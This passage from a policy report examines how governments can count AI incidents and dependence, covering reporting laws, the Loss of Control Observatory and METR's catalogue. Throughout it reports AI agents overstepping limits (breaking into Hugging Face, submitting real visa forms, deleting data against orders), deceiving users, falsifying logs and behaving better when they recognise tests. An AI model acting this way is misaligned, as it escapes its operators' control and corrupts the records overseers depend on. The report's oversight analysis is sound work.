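Here *N* is the estimated total number of incidents, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers on the two lists, and *m* is the number on both. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 400, and they share 60. The second list then includes 20 percent of the incidents on the first. If its 400 incidents are also 20 percent of all incidents, the total is 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 are on neither list.

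The method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news coverage don't meet this condition, because both will probably include an incident that makes the front page and will miss one that no journalist hears about.

Suppose 2,000 incidents occurred but only 600 made the news. One database contains 300 of those 600 and another contains 400. If they were compiled independently, they will share about 200, and the formula gives 300 × 400 / 200 = 600. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 1,400 that were not reported. Together the databases would hold 500 different incidents, so a government might conclude that they were nearly complete when they were missing three quarters of all incidents.

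Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one list covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese, they will share few incidents even if both are thorough. Analysts can also miss a match when the lists give the same event different titles. If they recognised only 30 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would double to 4,000.

A better estimate needs a second list from a different source, such as insurance claims, patient complaints or court cases. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, and is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Those submissions would help with the estimate only if they came from people who had seen the incident themselves rather than read about it.

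Companies have the best records but rarely share them because, McGregor explains, a written account of how a product hurt someone can become evidence in a lawsuit. That risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending its outcome. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information, though it is not labeled as harm. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents could also provide a list that does not depend on news coverage.

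McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build a shared system, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as planned. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have ways to exchange information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This is probably the easiest place to start, but it would reveal more about attacks on AI systems than about services that can no longer run without AI.

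### Which details would reveal dependence

A better incident form could provide some evidence of dependence. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria that countries could use to make their incident reports comparable. They started with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and an international list of product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 that supplied other important details.

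Seven of the 29 are mandatory: the title, a description, how AI was related to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Six criteria would be especially useful for detecting dependence, but only the first of these is mandatory:

| Criterion | What it could reveal | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI system was related to the incident | Whether people relied on it too much | Yes |
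| Name and version of the system | Whether failures in different sectors involve the same product | No |
| Link to critical functions or infrastructure | Which essential services AI failures affect | No |
| Breadth of deployment | Whether the system was a small trial or in use across a country | No |
| Interaction of several AI systems | Whether one system's failure affected others | No |
| Highest level of autonomy | Whether a person had to approve the system's actions | No |

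Suppose a hospital, a bank and a water company each report an outage on the same morning. If all three reports give the name and version of the AI system involved, a regulator can see at once whether they share a product. Without those details, the incidents look unrelated in the database. Even a product's name may not show which model it uses, so the regulator would also need a register of suppliers.

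The criterion on overreliance is flawed because it combines "overreliance and intentional misuse" in a single answer, which would be easy to split. Perset and colleagues illustrate overreliance with a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong treatment, and misuse with someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Both cases would fall under the same answer, although the doctor needed to check the AI's work and the other person needed to be stopped.

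Overreliance also differs from dependence. The doctor may have been able to choose the right treatment without AI but failed to check. To show whether a service could work without AI, the form would have to record what a fallback drill measures: how far output fell and how long staff took to restore an acceptable service. None of the 29 criteria covers this directly, although a reporter could include it in the description.

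A government could add these questions and keep the common format, since Perset and colleagues allow countries to adapt it and make more of the criteria mandatory. Each reported outage would then serve as an unplanned drill. The AI Incident Database already includes a 13-hour outage of Amazon's tool for tracking cloud costs in mainland China, in which an AI coding agent was reportedly involved. A record of how customers managed without the tool would give some indication of their dependence on it, which the length of the outage does not.

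### Harm that never becomes an event

A gradual loss of skill or oversight never produces a newsworthy event by itself. A radiologist may read scans a little less well each year, and a caseworker may gradually stop checking the AI's drafts. Neither change happens on a particular day, and often the people concerned don't notice it. Journalists have nothing to report, so there is no article for an editor to review or software to classify.

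Such changes can enter a database when someone takes an action that can be recorded as an event, such as filing a lawsuit. On 1 December 2026 the OECD monitor recorded as an incident a lawsuit against Google by parents in eight US states. They allege that its Gemini AI, which is built into software their children use at school, erodes critical thinking and makes cheating easier. If the parents are right, the harm had been building up for some time among many students, but the database has only one record, with the date of the lawsuit, and might have had none if they hadn't sued. The record doesn't establish whether the allegation is true. That would require testing what the students can do without AI.

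The number of incidents may fall as dependence grows. As an AI system becomes more reliable, it causes fewer newsworthy failures, and the people who use it get less practice working without it. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading system fails four times in its first year, when the radiologists can easily take over, and then runs without trouble for the next nine. The database would show an improvement, but during those nine years the hospital might lose the ability to read scans on its own. The first sign of that loss would be the next outage, and the database would record the date of the outage rather than when the ability was lost.

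## What companies must report to the state

The European Union and California already require companies to report serious AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The US federal government has asked companies for reports since October 2026, but no law clearly requires companies to provide them. These rules all focus on serious failures of powerful models, so they could help a government notice a sudden loss of control but would reveal little about dependence.

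### Who must report what

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
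| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | Yearly reports |
| US federal guidance | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents, if they choose to | An agent oversteps its operator's limits, or nearly does | None in law | Federal agencies | Whatever companies choose to share |

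In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that a serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously harms property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

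The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers who sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

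The AI Office can fine a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the unit responsible had only 36 people when its powers took effect in August, The Next Web reported. The Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

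California's threshold is higher. Summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describe four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone tampers with a model or steals it, and serious harm results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
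- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The report can be very short. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires it to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to say when the developer discovered the incident, even though the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

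California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The public can also report incidents to the office. The law exempts reports from public records requests, as the law firm Sidley notes, so outsiders will have to rely on the office's yearly summary.

Every three months, large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to a leading indicator, because developers must send them even if no harm has occurred.

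New York and Illinois shorten the deadline but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI system has clearly met that definition so far. A shorter deadline won't produce more reports if hardly anything qualifies.

### The federal process

The American federal reporting process developed within days in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unrequested actions during testing. According to Stan, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting system. The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

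*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

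This is a much better trigger for detecting loss of control than death or injury, because an agent can escape its limits without hurting anyone. But it excludes actions that a hacker tricks an agent into taking. If two agents leak the same file, one on its own and the other because of a hidden instruction on a web page, only the first leak counts as a control incident. A government would have to count both to know how often agents leak files.

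The guidance calls for more than a notification from companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a process in which companies preserve tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. How agencies will exchange what they learn is less clear. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

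### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. The case shows how these rules work in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

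On 8 July, OpenAI began a test of hacking ability that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board that others soon found.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

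The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

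Even with good access, the investigators had problems that a government inspector would also face. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work, so they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these as often unreliable. The datasets also lacked a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record.

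The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### How the rules applied to the case

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. California's fourth trigger seems the closest match, since some agents falsified their records. But it also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

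New York's law was not yet in force, and even if it had been, its definition would probably have led to the same result. Under the federal guidance, the break-in would count as a control incident because agents that were supposed to stay isolated worked together and attacked another company. But the agencies published that guidance three months later, and it is voluntary.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that the Act required a report, since the attack didn't clearly cause any of the harms the Act lists. But OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

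In a second EU case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and the company can tell whether the report met the "without undue delay" deadline.

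GovAI concludes that even when a company reports, the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public knows much of what it does about the Hugging Face case because a company chose to let in outside investigators. Another company could have told the AI Office the same facts and published nothing.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

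Anthropic's October disclosure is a useful comparison because the company itself reported the incident to the government. According to Hoefer, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

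In another episode from the disclosure, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference.

Companies have also been slow to report incidents after discovering them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then sent the email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

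An incident report would need three dates to separate slow discovery from slow disclosure: when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected. The time from incident to discovery would also be a useful indicator of control. If it lengthened from two days to two months, people would know less about what their agents were doing, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

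Some companies are making voluntary reports more regular. In September, OpenAI published a scheme for reporting cases in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such reports are valuable evidence but a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes ten may have better control than one that doesn't look and publishes none.

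Companies may also be missing many incidents, and a reporting duty cannot cover incidents they never noticed. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred in summer 2026.

### What the reports leave out

These reports omit most of what a government would need to measure dependence. They don't record how much each sector uses a model, so a government can't adjust for usage when comparing hospitals with banks.

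The reporting rules also omit near misses, except for the voluntary federal guidance. Suppose two developers each report four escapes in a year, but the first also recorded 36 attempts that its safeguards stopped, and the second recorded 396. The second developer's safeguards were more effective, stopping 99 percent of attempts rather than 90 percent. But its agents tried to escape ten times as often, which might worry a regulator more. A regulator who saw only the number of escapes could not detect either difference.

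The most serious omission from what companies must report may be the identity of a model's critical users. Companies do not have to list the services that would stop without the model, either in its technical documentation or in incident reports. In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. If an ambulance service's dispatch software relied on that model, the withdrawal could cause an emergency, so the Office would need to know about the dependence before acting.

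Developers may not know who uses their models either. A developer may have a contract with one software company, which sells a product built on the model to 40 hospitals. The developer's records would show only a single large customer in the software industry. European financial regulators' registers of technology suppliers could help trace which banks use a model, but most other critical functions have no equivalent.

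### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to establish which agent did what. In the Hugging Face case, such rules might have let investigators choose their own dates and given them more complete records. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it.

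According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log every case in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, then investigate the worst ones in depth. A complete log would help a government even if it never read most of the entries, because it could use the total to calculate what share of cases were serious.

Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily for investigations on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. Cybersecurity firms have more experience with ordinary break-ins but probably less with reconstructing why an AI agent did something, so an investigation could include both kinds of organisation.

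Matias and Zhang, who wrote a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab on New York's law, are more concerned about models that no developer can observe. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can run it on their own computer, and the developer may never learn what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. There might be no developer able to report such an incident.

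Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover every company involved in deploying a model, which could include the firm that hosts it, the one that builds an agent from it and the business that uses the agent. They also call for independent reporting, with strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest, and for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A small clinic, for example, might file a report if it took ten minutes to complete rather than two days.

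They also warn that training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable method for minimising this. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case suggest that the concern is realistic. A reporting system would therefore need logs that agents can't alter, as well as honest companies.

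A state would also need regular access to data on how models are used after release, because none of these changes would show how much critical functions use AI when nothing goes wrong. Developers could report use by sector every quarter, including how many actions agents took without a person's approval. Companies that resell a model could report how many customers they have in each critical sector, and operators of critical functions could name the models they rely on. The state could then link the three sets of data.

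Suppose a developer reports that health care accounts for 4 percent of its model's use, and adding its resellers' figures raises the share to 11 percent. Hospitals' own reports might then show that most of this use is for drafting letters, but that six hospitals use the model to assign emergency beds. The state would then know to hold a fallback drill at those six, which it could not have identified from the developer's figure alone.

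### The case against wider duties

Companies have good reasons to resist some reporting requirements. An incident report can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning the Hugging Face investigators could quote, and withheld some figures, to protect its intellectual property. Competitors could also identify a company's most profitable customers from its usage data.

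These concerns are stronger reasons to withhold information from the public than from the state. California already keeps incident reports out of public records. But hackers could target a confidential government database, especially if it listed the hospitals that could not work without a particular model.

Reporting also raises a privacy problem, because conversations with AI can include medical details and other secrets. A government could ask companies for totals instead of conversations, with small groups merged so that nobody could recognise a single clinic or person. Companies would still need to name critical users, since a government can't protect a service without knowing which one it is. The government could limit that list to organisations and leave out the people they serve.

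The volume of reports would also be a burden. If the AI Office's 36 people received 3,000 near-miss reports a year, each person would have about 83 to read, on top of their other work. Requiring full reports only for serious cases and a few standard fields for the rest would help, but someone would still have to check whether companies were sorting the cases correctly.

The most difficult objection is that penalties can make people report less. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. A stricter law could therefore reduce the number of reported incidents even as actual incidents increased.

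### What aviation does about this

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report close calls and mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or punish pilots. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before publishing reports in a database.

People who report also get some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which the authorities investigate separately. Confidential reporting therefore supplements mandatory reporting.

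A similar system for AI could accept confidential reports of near misses while the law continued to require reports of serious incidents. GovAI recommends a pilot scheme with a safe harbour, which would give companies limited protection from penalties if they report early and candidly. The protection would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or a company could hide an incident and then escape the consequences by reporting it.

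The comparison with aviation has limits. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who wrote a report. Only a few companies develop the most powerful AI models, and a detailed description of an incident might immediately identify the company involved. Pilots also have a personal reason to want safer flights, while a company may think mainly about its competitors and investors. Reports from individual engineers might be closer to the aviation model. The European Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected AI Act violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

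The body that receives the reports would need to be independent of those who impose penalties. CAISI, the American AI standards centre, has technical expertise, but its informal ties to the White House would make it less suitable. An engineer who doubted that a report would stay confidential would probably not send it.

The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents and weaknesses in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The proposal is mainly for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, and it isn't clear that it would protect a developer whose own agent caused one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the task force has also discussed how to get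 critical sectors to report such attacks, but that the law behind the sharing of information on cyberattacks expires in December.

A confidential reporting system could not show how often incidents happen, even if it were well trusted, because a rise in reports may only mean that people trust it more. Aviation safety analysts use such reports mainly to learn how things go wrong, and estimate incident rates from other data, such as flight hours and accident records.

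## Evidence of AI systems acting against instructions

A government can check companies' incident reports against what users post online, what outside evaluators find and how models behave in laboratory tests. This evidence shows that in ordinary use AI agents sometimes disobey instructions, deceive people and exceed their permissions, but not how often they do so or whether they are more likely to than a year ago.

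### Seven behaviours to watch for

The seven indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose grew out of four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that schedules staff and appointments:

| Indicator | What the hospital's agent might do |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly keep following its old priorities while appearing to follow new ones |
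| Manipulation | Press for approval from the staff who are easiest to persuade |
| Deception | Report that a night shift is covered when it isn't |
| Self-preservation | Hide its errors so that nobody corrects or replaces it |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtain access to the payroll system, which it was never meant to use |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Turn patients away, because in training it learned to keep the waiting list short rather than to get people treated |
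| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually apply safety rules less strictly after months of feedback from busy staff |

One event can match several indicators. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the user that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the incident as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so a government that tallied each indicator separately would count it three times.

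Some indicators need more interpretation than others. A log can show that an agent entered a system it had no permission to use, but an observer has to infer scheming because it involves a hidden goal. An agent that reports false success may be concealing something, or it may have learned in training that confident answers earn higher ratings.

Most of the cases that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues document come from experiments. Researchers need other sources to find out whether the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

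### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds incidents

People who use chatbots and coding agents often post screenshots when something strange happens. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these posts from X, formerly Twitter. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its method and its first five months of data, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

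1. Software searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950.
2. A fast, cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. This left 183,420, or about 5 percent.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
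4. Software merged posts that seemed to describe the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases individually. This left 698 separate incidents.

The researchers define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Their count also includes "scheming-related" incidents that meet only half of this definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

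In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. In the highest-scoring case, rated 8 out of 9, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this.

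Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents. They found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database, since an agent that disobeys a programmer rarely makes the news. The Observatory therefore records incidents that a news-based count would miss.

### How reliable the scores are

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with the experts' combined rating of the nine models, at 0.77.

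This doesn't mean that the model judges better than a person. The combined rating was usually the average of the experts' two scores, and averaging cancels out some of each person's errors, so it is easier to match than a single expert's score. The researchers also chose Claude Opus 4.6 because of its result on these 52 posts, and a model chosen this way has usually benefited from some luck, so a new set of posts would give a fairer test.

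The sample also included posts the researchers had picked as examples of each behaviour, and posts they thought showed none of them. The official count depends on a finer distinction, between scores of 4 and 5. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual but other explanations remain plausible. A 5 means scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than an ordinary mistake, although the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful.

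The figure of 698 incidents is a reasonable count of the posts that passed a particular test, but a small change in the test would have given a very different number. Of those posts, 516 scored exactly 5, which was the threshold. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A threshold of 6 would have given 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

Even rare errors could affect the total, because the model scored so many posts. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 1,000, that would add about 183 false reports, a fifth of the 895. A constant error rate would not explain the rise in the count, though. It would have added about 31 false reports in the first month and 53 in the last. Subtracting these from the monthly counts, ignoring duplicates, would make the growth steeper.

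### Whether agents are misbehaving more

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, an increase by a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that expressed a negative reaction to AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. The share of posts passing the first screening that qualified as incidents rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, so more discussion of AI misbehaving doesn't fully explain the increase.

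The increase could still come from people using agents more. During those five months, companies released several models designed to act as agents, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, also came out. As people switch from chatbots to agents, which can delete files as well as write text, the Observatory will find more incidents even if each agent behaves as well as before.

The size of this effect depends on a number nobody outside the companies has. Suppose the chance that a user posts an incident stayed the same:

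| Growth in the use of agents | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|
| No growth | 4.9 times as many |
| Doubled | About 2.5 times as many |
| Grew fivefold | Almost no change |
| Grew tenfold | About half as many |

Users' likelihood of posting may also have changed. If they learned that a full screenshot is more persuasive than a complaint, more of their posts would score 5. The comparison with other posts about scheming corrects for how much people discuss the subject, but not for the quality of their evidence.

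Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers who use AI in their work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. A nurse may not recognise that an agent has exceeded its permissions, and confidentiality rules may forbid a ministry official to post a transcript. The Observatory could therefore miss misbehaviour in the services a government most needs to protect.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this. They write that more capable models, wider use, different reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave could each explain the rise, and that their method can't measure that tendency without data on total use. They argue, for several reasons, that the count is still useful.

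Many users never post about the incidents they see, so the true number is probably higher than a count based on posts. The trend in that count is accurate only if the share of incidents that users post stays the same.

Another argument is that imperfect reports can still give early warning. The researchers compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report side effects of medicines. A sudden cluster of similar reports is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows the exact rate. But a medicines regulator can find out how many patients took a drug, whereas the Observatory doesn't know how much people use AI agents.

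The researchers also have to separate scheming from incompetence. Google's coding tool Antigravity once erased a user's entire drive after the user asked it to clear a cache, but it may have misunderstood the request. The scoring instructions tell the model to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that incompetence will become a less plausible explanation as models improve. The user's loss is the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Backups and clearer instructions help against mistakes, while deliberate concealment calls for monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

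### The July 2026 figure

The Observatory's later figures attracted more attention. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gave the exact numbers as 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026.

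The Observatory's paper counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. On these figures, incidents were about as frequent in July as in late winter, and the doubling since June partly reflects a low count in June. July could still be a record for a calendar month, or the Observatory may have changed its method between the two counts.

The difference between June and July is too large to be random variation, but its cause is unclear. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The disclosure may have made users more alert to such behaviour and more willing to post about it.

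The researchers also reported that a growing proportion of incidents showed more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions. This proportion might be a better indicator than the total number of incidents. If use doubles and nothing else changes, severe and mild incidents both double, so the severe share stays the same. The share would still rise if users became less interested in posting minor cases. The Observatory could help by publishing each month how many incidents received each score.

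The OECD's AI incident monitor then added an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), based on news reports of the July figure. A government that combined the two sources would count the Observatory's 306 incidents and then count the news about them as one more incident.

Companies' own records seem to contain far more cases than users post. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be harmless. The companies know how many times their agents ran, so they could calculate the share of runs that produce such episodes, which the Observatory can't do.

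### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, keeps a smaller and more detailed list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

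Keeping these scores separate makes the results easier to interpret, because an agent can overreach without deceiving anyone, for example by openly deleting files it was told to leave alone. It can also deceive its user without acting outside its task, for example by claiming to have run a test it never ran. The Observatory might score both cases 5, because its single number combines how serious the behaviour was with how strong the evidence is.

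METR's scale also reflects how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Its four tiers range from agents that stayed within their task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A government could use the scale to judge whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for the behaviour its agents have already shown.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some cases approached the severity needed to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs without its operators' permission. The agents seemed far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

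These results are reassuring about the cases METR knows of, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

Readers also can't use the catalogue to identify a trend or compare companies. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick review that found more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports, including 13 about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and three came from OpenAI. The difference may only reflect how much detail each company publishes.

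### Why models that recognise tests are harder to assess

A laboratory test has an advantage over both lists, because the tester knows how many times the model ran and can calculate a rate. A government could repeat the same test on every new model and track how the rate changes.

Tests can show whether AI models act against instructions only if the models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for behaviour related to scheming. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that a lack of it increased such behaviour.

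As models get better at recognising tests, a test can give better results without any real improvement. The measured rate is

*r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂*

where *a* is the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, *r₁* is the rate of covert behaviour in those runs, and *r₂* is the rate in the others. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2 percent of runs that it recognises and 10 percent of runs that it doesn't. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, the measured rate is 8.4 percent. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 80 percent, the measured rate falls to 3.6 percent. A regulator would see misbehaviour fall by more than half, although both models would act covertly 10 percent of the time in real use.

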